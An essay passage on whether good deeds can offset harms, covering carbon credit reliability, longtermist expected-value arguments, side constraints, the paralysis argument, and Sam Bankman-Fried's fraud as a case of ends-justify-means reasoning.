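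The size of a harm doesn't explain why offsetting it seems acceptable or not. In Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), Alexander saw no objection to a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year if its owner prevents 1.1 million tons elsewhere. But he would not feel entitled to spit in a stranger's face after giving money to a fund that prevents spitting. At the death rate John and colleagues cite, emitting a million tonnes of carbon dioxide without the offset would kill about 226 people.

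Preventing harm of the same kind doesn't excuse the original harm either. Marvin the arsonist prevents deaths by fire, but he is still a murderer. John and colleagues also mention a parody website that advised people who had cheated on their partners to pay someone else not to cheat.

Our ability to identify the victim may not explain why killing seems worse. John and colleagues describe a machine that kills a random person in a nearby town when someone presses a button. Pressing it would be wrong even though nobody could name the victim in advance, and saving two people in another town would not change that.

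Consent can make an offset acceptable. In *Can we offset immorality* (2016), the philosopher Amanda Askell gives the example of someone who misses a friend's game and takes the friend out to dinner instead. If the friend prefers the dinner, there is little to complain about. But neither the people whom Nikita's emissions endanger nor the millionaire's victim has consented, so consent can't explain why we treat the two cases differently.

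Timing matters when an offset can prevent the harm. Askell describes taking a yogurt from a housemate's fridge and replacing it before the housemate gets home, so the housemate is never harmed. But whether the millionaire saved his two strangers a year before the murder or a year after it, he would have done nothing for the man he kills.

The most convincing explanation is that people have rights against being harmed, and doing good to others does not satisfy those rights. The murdered man has a claim that the two strangers can't waive for him. If Nikita's offset works, each person's prospects are as good as if she had stayed home, so nobody can complain that she put them in more danger. This also explains why Meg may go boating and Greg may not, although they remove the same amount of poison.

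Alexander's own explanation is that "you can offset axiology, but not morality". He uses "axiology" to mean how good or bad the state of the world is, and "morality" to mean the shared rules that let people trust one another. Emitting carbon makes the world worse but doesn't break these rules, while murder and spitting do. This explanation fits our reactions, but it means that what Nikita may do to a farmer in 2080 depends on what her neighbors happen to condemn today. A society with no rule against mistreating foreigners could mistreat them and offset the harm with good works.

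John and colleagues argue more generally against offsets that leave the victims uncompensated. If one small wrong can be offset, then presumably a slightly worse wrong can be too, with a larger offset. After enough of these steps, Marvin may burn down the house if he gives enough to charity. To avoid this conclusion, they deny that even the smallest wrong can be offset without compensating the victims. Their argument resembles the old puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so there can be no bald men. It is open to the same objection, that a limit can exist even if it is vague. But unlike someone who relies on the victims' rights, anyone who thinks that good done to some people can cancel harm to others has to say roughly where the limit lies.

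### Duties to help and duties not to harm

Foerster distinguishes between using a good deed to offset the wrongness of an act and using it to offset the blame a person deserves overall. His example is Jeff, who eats meat but gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities, which prevents as much suffering as his meals cause. If we judge Jeff against the best he could do, his donation doesn't make eating meat permissible, because he could give the $200 and also stop eating meat.

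Some consequentialists compare what Jeff does only with what he would actually do otherwise. They may therefore permit him to eat meat if, as a vegetarian, he would keep the $200. This lets Jeff justify eating meat by his own stinginess. One of Alexander's readers made a similar point about the millionaire, comparing him to a hostage-taker who will save the strangers only if he is allowed to commit his murder.

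Foerster is more willing to let good deeds offset blame. If Jeff eats meat but gives a kidney to a stranger, he might be no worse a person overall, even if eating meat is still wrong. But Foerster thinks a good deed earns much less praise when a person does it mainly to offset his own blame.

Kant's distinction between imperfect and perfect duties is more useful to activists. We have to fulfill an imperfect duty, such as helping others, only some of the time, so a person who has helped Gail may not have to help Ben. A perfect duty applies all the time. Foerster's example is the duty not to harm people intentionally. On this view, a campaigner who has given away a tenth of her income for ten years may turn down the next appeal, but her gifts don't entitle her to drive carelessly past a school.

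The claim that past giving reduces how much more a person must give has practical support. Alexander wrote in another Slate Star Codex essay that he gave little while he believed no amount would be enough, and pledged a tenth of his income after meeting people who agreed that a tenth was enough. This is evidence of what gets people to give, but they may owe more. The next child with malaria is just as sick however much a donor gave last year, and a strict consequentialist would say the donor should keep giving. Most of us would also expect someone who has given a tenth to pull a drowning child out of a pond. Past giving probably entitles people to be choosier about whom they help, but not to ignore an emergency in front of them.

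The claim that past giving does not reduce the duty not to harm is stronger. A person can fulfill this duty toward everyone at once by harming no one, so she never has to choose whom to leave out. Past harm may even increase what she owes. Tank argues in *Offsetting and Past Emissions* that because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long, justice requires people to offset their past emissions as well as their present ones.

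The strongest opposing argument appeals to how much good the money could do. *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, also by Berkey, considers a person who has wrongly put an unjustly privileged group at risk. Berkey thinks she has a special reason to make it up to them, but that saving people from malaria can sometimes outweigh it. He may be right about how she should spend her money afterwards, but it doesn't follow that she could have planned the wrong in advance and counted the donation as permission.

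Barry and Cullity consider someone who wants to do something just for fun that will produce emissions. She could do it and offset the emissions, do it and give the offset money to a better cause, or have fun in a way that emits less and still give the money to the better cause. They doubt that she can justify leaving other people at serious risk by saying that she spent the money that would have protected them on somebody else. But they admit that she still has to explain why she didn't choose the third option.

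### What ten tonnes of credits buy

All of this assumes the offset works. Nikita would normally buy carbon credits, each supposed to represent one tonne removed from the air or kept out of it. Broome put the price at about $10 a tonne, so offsetting her ten tonnes would cost about $100.

A carbon credit offsets nothing if the reduction would have happened without the sale. For example, a landowner may sell credits for sparing a forest that he never intended to cut down. Offset sellers use the term "additionality" for the requirement that the sale cause the reduction. Barry and Cullity apply a moral version of this requirement in an example that Berkey recounts. A town pays a man to take 100 units of poison out of the river. He does so, goes boating, and puts 100 units back. He can't count the removal as an offset, because he already owed it to the town.

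The reduction also has to last. Trees release their carbon when they die and rot, so someone would have to keep replanting the forest, even after the buyer's death, as Broome noted. And only one party can count each tonne. The blog post *Offset Norms* suggests that a business traveler need not buy offsets if her employer already does. But if Nikita claims a tonne that a government also counts toward its climate target, and the government lets a factory emit one more tonne as a result, they have used one reduction to excuse two emissions.

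Probst and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined studies of projects that had issued credits for almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all credits at the time. They estimated that less than 16 percent of these credits represented real reductions. The share varied greatly between types of project:

| Type of credit | Share that is real | Tonnes cut by ten credits | Credits needed to cut ten tonnes |
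|---|---|---|---|
| All projects studied | under 16% | under 1.6 | at least 63 |
| Efficient cooking stoves | 11% | 1.1 | 91 |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% | 2.5 | 40 |
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas | 68% | 6.8 | 15 |
| Wind power in China | no significant reduction | about 0 | no number is enough |

If Nikita's ten credits are typical of these, they offset at most 1.6 of her ten tonnes. If she would have stayed at home without the credits, buying them has made the climate worse. Buying 63 credits for about $630 would offset all ten tonnes only if they were as good as the average, which a buyer can't easily check. The projects were not a random sample of the market, and newer ones may be better, but stoves and wind farms were among the projects that Broome recommended. If Nikita trusted the seller, she has a reasonable excuse until she learns how few credits are real.

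People who count on a future good to excuse a present harm face the same problems without any of the checks. Even if the good arrived in full, they would usually be in Greg's position, having helped one group and harmed another. Carbon credits have registries that number each credit and record who has used it, yet most of the credits that Probst and colleagues examined did not represent real emissions cuts. No registry records a revolutionary's promise of a just society, or an engineer's plan to make AI safe after helping to make it more powerful. Nor can anyone compare the promised society with a similar one nearby, as researchers do with forests.

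## Bostrom's estimate of future lives and the limits on harming for their sake

Nikita's ten carbon credits offset less than two tonnes of gas. People who work to prevent human extinction can claim a far larger benefit, because if they succeed, every later human life depends partly on what they did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the value of such work in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

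The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets out Bostrom's calculation. Suppose that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and that each lives for a hundred years. The future then holds 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, saves on average

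10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

or a hundred million. Bostrom called his assumptions conservative because they leave out people on other planets and conscious computer programs.

Estimates like this one support longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the stronger view that our effect on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. It cites estimates of 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, and 10³⁶ if it settles the Milky Way. For comparison, it estimates that saving a life with malaria nets costs about $4,000.

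Suppose Irena runs an agency that prepares for engineered plagues. To find out how fast a germ would spread through a city, she secretly releases a mild one, which kills 1,000 people. What she learns lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸. On Bostrom's figures, she has saved an expected 100,000 lives for each one she took. If saving lives entitled her to take an equal number, this gain would excuse 100,000 such releases.

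### Doubts about the effect

Irena might be wrong about her experiment. Her results could leak, for example, and help somebody build a worse germ. Suppose she has a 50.1 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ and a 49.9 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The average gain is then

(0.501 − 0.499) × 10⁸ = 200,000 lives

which is still 200 times the number she killed. For the gain to fall to 1,000 lives, her chance of lowering the risk would have to be only 50.0005 percent. Nobody can estimate the effect of a germ test on human extinction that precisely, least of all the person who wants to run the test. This is the kind of forecast that Berlin distrusted, but his distrust helps only if Irena has no basis for leaning either way. If she may lean even slightly toward success, the number is large enough to do the rest.

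Like Marta, Irena must consider what happens if people find out. A scandal might close every agency like hers and raise the risk of extinction. On Bostrom's figures, an increase of only 10⁻¹³ in that risk is as bad as the 1,000 deaths. This gives longtermists a strong practical reason to avoid atrocities, but the reason has almost nothing to do with the people who die in them. The reason also weakens as Irena becomes more confident of keeping the secret.

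Others object to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers at all. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand lives for certain with a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, yet someone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Philosophers call the willingness to take such gambles "fanaticism". This matters in practice because some rich supporters of longtermist causes, such as Bankman-Fried, were willing to take large risks.

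Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their case could fail, but they tentatively accept multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers of lives. Beckstead and Thomas, whom they cite, imagine a series of gambles, each with a very slightly lower chance of winning than the one before and a much larger prize. Anyone who prefers saving a thousand lives for certain to taking the last gamble must at some point refuse to move to the next one, however much larger its prize is.

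Greaves and MacAskill add that a whole society can often change the odds by more than a tiny amount. They suggest that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe caused by AI. A single donor who gives $10,000 might change the risk of extinction by only one in ten billion, and they are less sure about that case. Irena's 10⁻⁸ is also very small. By a figure they cite, it is about the risk of dying while cycling a third of a mile.

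### Background risk

Under Bostrom's multiplication, Irena gets credit for all the lives of the next billion years. This is correct only if humanity is sure to survive after escaping the danger she reduces. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that other dangers, in this century and later ones, make the gain much smaller.

His simplest model assumes that *v* people live in each century and that humanity has the same chance *r* of going extinct in every century. It survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected number of future lives is therefore

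v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

Some people who worry about extinction put the risk for this century at around 20 percent. If the risk stayed that high every century, we could expect only four more centuries' worth of people. At ten billion lives per century, that would be 40 billion.

The formula is also the chance of surviving this century, 1 − *r*, multiplied by the *v*/*r* lives we can expect if we do. Now suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*, so the gain is

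fr × v/r = fv

Someone who removed all of this century's risk would thus gain one century's worth of lives. Irena removes 10⁻⁸ from a risk of 0.2, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ of that risk. With ten billion lives per century, this amounts to 500 lives saved. She killed 1,000 people, so on these figures she has done more harm than good. With Bostrom's smaller population of a billion, she would have saved 50.

The result depends heavily on the level of risk. The right-hand column supposes, as before, that the work has a 49.9 percent chance of raising the risk instead:

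| Risk of extinction in every century | Lives saved by a cut of 10⁻⁸ | Lives saved if the work may backfire |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 200 |
| 0.0001% | 100 million | 200,000 |

Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives holds only when existential risk is one in a million per century. If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, a higher estimate of the risk makes the same reduction less valuable. This is awkward for campaigners, who usually stress how dangerous the present is.

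It also affects the cost-effectiveness of work like Irena's. Thorstad examines Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the benefit of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by one percent. Their lowest figure was 12.5 cents per year of life saved. With a background risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rises to $50, and if the spending reduces the risk only in this century, it rises to $250. Thorstad puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100.

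Thorstad thinks Bostrom's calculation contains two mistakes besides neglecting background risk. One is to measure risk over a billion years when people today can mostly affect only their own century and perhaps a few after it. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20 percent. A very small reduction in risk over a billion years therefore requires a very large reduction in almost every century.

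The other mistake is to assume that the population will stay near the number that Earth could support. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3, and in many countries they have well below the two or so that keep a population steady. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, Geruso and Spears calculated that if the average settled at 1.66, there would be only 20 to 30 billion more births, even without a catastrophe. Irena's cut would then save at most 300 lives.

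This projection deserves less confidence than the point about background risk. Fertility more than halved in under sixty years, so a forecast that holds it steady for many centuries could easily be wrong in either direction. Groups with large families might grow, or machines might make children easier to raise. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that washing machines and disposable diapers did not stop the decline. He concedes that the future is uncertain, but even a moderate chance of a shrinking population lowers the average.

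### Whether the danger will pass

Many longtermists think the risk of extinction is high now but will fall sharply if humanity gets through the next century or two. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. On this view, our powers have outgrown our wisdom, and we will be fairly safe once our wisdom catches up. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea. The philosopher Toby Ord has defended it, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

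If they are right, Irena's numbers recover. Suppose the 20 percent risk lasts for *N* centuries, including this one, and V is the number of lives we can expect once it has ended. Thorstad's formula for the gain is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × fV

The first part counts lives during the dangerous period and the second counts lives after it. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1 percent, the first part is 180 lives and the second is about 80,000. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the total is about 1,900, and if it lasts fifty, the total is back to about 500. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend and a long life ahead if she survives. She should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the danger lasted all year, she would almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time she had left.

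Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. Cooperation between countries might help, since a world government would care about everyone's survival and not just one country's. But China and India each contain more than 15 percent of the world's population, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of their governments has now. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs a much larger change. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that richer societies will spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who fear extinction blame new technology. He adds that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that can push an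 asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it.

He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting one body in control of all the risks. Some longtermists would regard that as the most important case.

The blog post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the strongest reply, which is that Thorstad's result depends on being almost certain that the danger won't pass. Suppose Irena thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the risk will drop to one in a million after two centuries, and a 99 percent chance that it will stay at 20 percent forever. Her cut in the risk is then worth about 800,000 lives on average, nearly all of them from the unlikely case. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, also finds a published reply to Thorstad persuasive.

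The arithmetic in this reply seems right. Thorstad has shown that Bostrom's number depends on how safe the distant future will be, but he hasn't shown that the number is small. But nobody has evidence about the risk of extinction in the year 3000, so Irena can get 500 lives or 800,000 by changing a guess from zero to one percent. She will choose between these figures while planning an experiment that only the larger one would justify.

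### What strong longtermism permits

If the calculation can't rule out Irena's release, the case against it has to come from limits on what she is permitted to do to people. Greaves and MacAskill do not assume consequentialism, and they allow for such limits. Their argument about what people ought to do starts from the premise that a person should choose one of the best options available if the stakes are very high, no serious side constraint rules it out, and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. They apply it mainly to giving money and choosing a career, where nobody has to kill anyone to help the far future. Wilkinson emphasizes the same restriction.

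In a footnote, they ask whether the French Revolution's good effects on later generations would justify the guillotine. They answer no, for two reasons. First, "something closer to absolutism" is plausible for constraints this serious, so a better expected result isn't enough to override them. Second, people who want to help the far future can nearly always do about as much good without breaking such a constraint. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

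Their second reason works well against Irena, who could have tracked a harmless powder through the city or asked for volunteers. Dewey likewise told Trotsky to compare every available method before choosing one. But if no harmless substitute would work, Irena could say that her case was one of the rare exceptions.

The other reason must then be enough by itself, and a constraint that is only nearly absolute may not rule out harm when the numbers are this large. Suppose the constraint can be broken to save a million people for each one killed. Bostrom's figures give Irena a ratio of only 100,000 to one. But if the future holds 10³⁶ lives, her cut in the risk saves 10²⁸ on average, which would override any constraint with a threshold of ordinary size. To rule out her action, the constraint must either be absolute or depend on something other than the average number of lives saved. It might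 allow exceptions only when breaking it would very probably prevent a disaster. Torturing a prisoner to find a bomb might pass that test, but Irena's release would fail it, because there is a 99.999999 percent chance that it makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

Other philosophers doubt that high stakes create even the duties that Greaves and MacAskill describe. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the principle that constraints and personal prerogatives tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that strong longtermism conflicts with theories that do not allow small claims to be added up across many people. On such a theory, Irena cannot override one person's claim not to die because a vast number of people would each gain a 10⁻⁸ chance of some benefit.

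Greaves and MacAskill reply that this argument proves too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would have made almost no difference to any particular person's prospects, yet he may have had a duty to fight. They concede that their examples do not involve failing to save many identifiable people. This is a large concession, because a donor who moves money from fighting malaria to preventing extinction may be doing that. Irena does something worse, and to people who are easy to find.

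Most of the people in Bostrom's total may also have no claim on anyone. If humanity dies out, people who would have lived in the year 3000 never exist, so nobody has wronged them by breaking a promise or taking something from them. Some philosophers hold that making existing people happy improves the world but that adding happy people does not in itself do so. On that view, the benefit of Irena's cut is that it would save, on average, about 80 of the eight billion people alive today. Longtermists generally reject this view, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that their case holds under several plausible views in population ethics. Even if they are right that more lives would be better, the 1,000 people in the city have a complaint against Irena that people who never exist cannot have.

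### The paralysis argument

People who will exist in the future can be harmed. Someone who buries leaking poison under a school that will open in fifty years harms its pupils, even though none of them has been born. A side constraint against harming should therefore protect them too. But if it covers every remote effect of what we do, it forbids almost everything.

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, use the example of driving to the supermarket for milk. The drive slightly delays other people in traffic, and some of them may conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, and so which child is born. That child grows up, drives, has accidents and delays other people in turn. Each trip has a real chance of starting such a chain of events, which over the centuries may cause hundreds or thousands of deaths and prevent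 about as many.

A consequentialist can let the deaths caused and the deaths prevented cancel out. Someone who believes in a constraint against harming cannot, because the constraint makes reasons against harming people stronger than reasons to benefit them. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of magic dice that, when rolled, give you a dollar and about an even chance of saving a life or killing someone. Most people who accept the constraint would say that you may not roll them. But then it is hard to see why you may drive to the shop for milk, which is worth little more than the dollar. People will also die if you stay at home, but you will only have allowed their deaths.

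MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion that people should sit still is absurd, and that defenders of the constraint must give something up. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, these defenders can stay paralyzed, change a core part of their moral view or join consequentialists in trying to improve the long-run future. MacAskill and Mogensen favor accepting a demanding duty to benefit the far future, which would give people a strong enough reason to act.

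This response should worry the people in Irena's city, because if large benefits to the far future can outweigh the deaths that follow from a drive, a defender of the constraint has to explain why they can't also outweigh the deaths that follow from a germ. A more natural response is to limit what the constraint covers. It might apply only to harms that a person can foresee, or only to harms that don't pass through the free choices of other people. Barry and Cullity's distinction suggests another limit, since the driver changes who suffers a harm without making anyone more likely to suffer it.

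MacAskill and Mogensen consider replies of all three kinds and reject them. The dice are a problem for the third, since rolling them may also leave everyone's chance of dying the same, and it still seems wrong to roll them for a dollar. So the exact limits of the constraint aren't settled, but it applies to Irena wherever we set them. She knows that the germ will kill people, it kills them without anyone else's decision, and she has put everyone in the city in more danger.

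In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Charlotte Unruh starts from the view that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it, and considers Mogensen and MacAskill's challenge that this view breaks down once we count the indirect long-term effects of everyday behavior. Unruh's earlier thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm as a practical guide to decisions about the distant future.

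The thesis also argues that we need a better account of harm. Philosophers usually say that an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. As one part of a combined account, Unruh instead compares how the person is afterwards with how she was before. The choice matters in cases like the supermarket drive, where nobody can say how things would otherwise have gone. Irena's victims were harmed on either account, because they were well on Monday, had died by Friday, and would have lived if she had not released the germ.

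### The charge that any means would be justified

Critics of longtermism say its estimates of future lives will weaken limits like these. The philosopher Alice Crary writes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that if avoiding extinction were as important as longtermists believe, it "would justify almost any means", including steps that led to the deaths of millions. She acknowledges that not all longtermists contemplate extreme measures and that some actively oppose them, but she thinks even those opponents offer few safeguards against reasoning like a dictator.

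Crary credits this point to Émile Torres, one of longtermism's best-known critics. Torres imagines a person choosing between two buttons, one that saves a billion living people from electrocution and one that makes an existential catastrophe very slightly less likely. Torres says Bostrom would obviously press the second. But if the future holds 10¹⁶ lives and the second button lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10⁻⁸, it saves an expected 100 million lives, a tenth as many as the first, so Bostrom should press the first. Bostrom also considered a future with 10⁵⁴ conscious beings living in computer simulations, however, and even a small chance of that future would make the second button better.

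The choice between the buttons raises a different question from Irena's release. Whoever presses the second button fails to save a billion people but does not electrocute them, so a constraint against harming doesn't apply. Strong longtermism is most open to criticism here, because its defenders rule out the guillotine more clearly than they rule out letting a billion people die. Crary makes this kind of objection when she says that longtermists treat climate change as less urgent because it probably won't kill everyone, although it is already killing people who did little to cause it.

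Crary's charge about violent means is stronger as a warning about what readers may take from the argument than as an account of what longtermists have argued. Greaves and MacAskill limit their premise to cases without serious side constraints, so nobody can derive permission for Irena's release from it. But the number of future lives is easy to remember and repeat, and people can use it without the premise. Greaves and MacAskill discuss atrocities only in a footnote, which gives some support to her remark about safeguards.

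Longtermists need not make such large claims. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, suggests that helping people out of poverty may do as much for the future as almost anything else, and is worth doing even if it doesn't. Greaves and colleagues introduce their volume with the weaker claim that the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, and its contributors include critics as well as supporters. Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that he agrees the future matters but doubts that improving it is the most important thing to do now. He is writing a book that combines many moderate objections to the stronger view, because he distrusts claims that it has a single fatal flaw.

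Crary thinks her criticism also covers the weaker view, since that view relies on the same detached way of adding up well-being. But someone who holds only that the far future is one important concern among others can fund plague research and refuse to test germs on a city without seeing any conflict. Irena needs the stronger view, along with a high estimate of how safe the distant future will be and a constraint on harming that averages can override.

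## Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX and fraud in the name of doing good

Sam Bankman-Fried took other people's money while saying he was working for the good of the world. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, when he was 27, and within two years he was a billionaire who planned to give away nearly all of his fortune, much of it to longtermist causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and he is serving a 25-year prison sentence.

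### Earning to give

Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, suggested that he consider earning to give, which means taking a high-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Suppose a graduate could work for a malaria charity for $50,000 a year or for a trading firm for $300,000. If she becomes a trader and gives the charity half her pay, it can hire three people, and it would probably have filled the original post without her. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), MacAskill used this argument to defend even some lucrative careers that many people consider morally dubious.

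Bankman-Fried took a job at the trading firm Jane Street and reportedly gave away about half of what he earned. In 2017 he left and started his own trading firm, Alameda Research.

Most people who earn to give do it as programmers, doctors or bankers and cheat nobody. But the arrangement separates the good a person does from the work that pays for it. A trader who cheats his clients can still donate, and donate more, whereas a nurse who neglects her patients undermines the good she is there to do. The donation also comes after the work, so anyone who takes moral credit for it in advance is relying on a good deed not yet done, as in prospective licensing.

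### What happened to the customers' money

In June 2026, a federal appeals court reviewed the evidence in *United States of America v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (reprinted by FindLaw). Customers deposited money with FTX to trade cryptocurrencies. Alameda, which Bankman-Fried also controlled, was the exchange's largest customer. Gary Wang, who founded FTX with Bankman-Fried, testified that the two of them had built "special privileges" into FTX's code that let Alameda withdraw unlimited amounts. Meanwhile, Bankman-Fried told the public that customers' money was safe and that FTX did not invest it.

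Cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022. Alameda's assets, minus its debts, fell from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June, and its lenders began to recall their loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. Customers' money also paid for investments, political donations and real estate. On November 2 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

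The court described the evidence in the light most favorable to the prosecution, as appeals courts do after a conviction. The main witnesses were former colleagues who had agreed to cooperate with prosecutors, but their accounts matched. Before prosecutors charged anyone, Ellison had also told Alameda's staff at a secretly recorded meeting that Bankman-Fried had decided to repay the loans with customers' money.

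At sentencing, trial judge Lewis Kaplan listed losses of about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Kaplan also ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit $11.02 billion.

Bankman-Fried is still fighting the verdict. Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026), and the appeals court upheld the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture in June. In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, as Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports. He has also applied for a presidential pardon, according to Grinstein's *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon* (2026). He asked for the pardon to take effect after he completes his sentence.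 It would restore rights such as voting but would not release him early, according to White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, which adds that President Trump has been reluctant to pardon him. News outlets had reported no decision on the Supreme Court petition or the pardon by early December 2026.

### His views on rules and on betting everything

Ellison, who had been Bankman-Fried's girlfriend, gave the most direct evidence about his ethics. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that utilitarian attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not work. She said he believed the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good, and that working for him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal".

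In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried on a podcast whether he would play, and keep playing, a double-or-nothing game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying the one we have. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided that the second Earth doubled the value of the first. Cowen objected that he would almost certainly end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

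Each round multiplies the expected value by

0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02

so someone who cares only about expected value should always play again. But a player has something left only if he has won every round:

| Rounds | Value if he wins them all | Chance of having anything left | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

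After ten rounds, the expected value is up by 22 percent, but the world is gone in about 839 cases out of 840. The average rises only because the one remaining case is worth 1,024 Earths.

Professional gamblers avoid this by staking only part of their money. The usual guide is the Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes a fortune grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet that wins 51 percent of the time, the formula gives a stake of 2 percent. In a Twitter thread in December 2020, Bankman-Fried considered a bet with a Kelly stake of $10,000 out of $100,000. He wrote that he would stake about $50,000 because the value of money was close to linear for him, meaning that the second billion was worth nearly as much as the first.

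An altruist may have reason to take risks with his own fortune that a selfish person would refuse. A second million bed nets protects about as many children as the first million did, whereas a second yacht adds little for someone who already owns one.

But Bankman-Fried was not betting only his own fortune. Suppose, with simplified figures, that he has $10 billion, holds another $8 billion for customers, and makes a bet that will double his fortune or wipe out both. At 51 percent, the expected result is

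0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 18 = −3.72

or a loss of $3.7 billion. He would need a 64 percent chance of winning just to break even. So someone who really counted everybody's money equally would turn the bet down. Cowen's game has the same feature, since everyone on Earth is part of the stake and nobody has asked them.

### Whether the future good caused the fraud

Bankman-Fried's philosophy would have made it easier for him to take the money, but this doesn't show that it was why he took it. Ellison's testimony is better evidence about her than about him, because she was describing a change in herself. But she was also hoping for a lighter sentence, and saying that her boss's philosophy had worn down her conscience was more sympathetic than most explanations she could have given.

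Ordinary motives explain much of what happened. In June 2022 Alameda's lenders wanted their money back, and Bankman-Fried stood to lose his company, his wealth and his fame. Others in the same position have robbed their customers without any interest in philosophy. Alex Mashinsky, who ran the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to twelve years. He had never claimed to be maximizing the good of the world. Kaplan thought that Bankman-Fried had wanted political power. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told Congress that what happened there was plain embezzlement.

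Poor controls made the fraud easy. Ray, who had wound up Enron, wrote in a court filing that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Bankman-Fried testified that his biggest mistake was having no risk management team. This account was convenient for him because it presents a theft as an oversight, and it doesn't explain the false balance sheets. But a risk officer with real authority might have stopped the withdrawals, whatever the motive.

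How he spent the money is mixed evidence. The FTX Future Fund, his foundation for longtermist projects, had committed about $160 million by September 2022, or 2 percent of what customers lost. He may have meant to give far more later, as he had always said. The houses in the Bahamas are harder to explain as a means to a better world. The cause could explain them only as a license, in the way that Marta's ten years of service might have made her feel entitled to the petty cash, and greed explains them at least as well.

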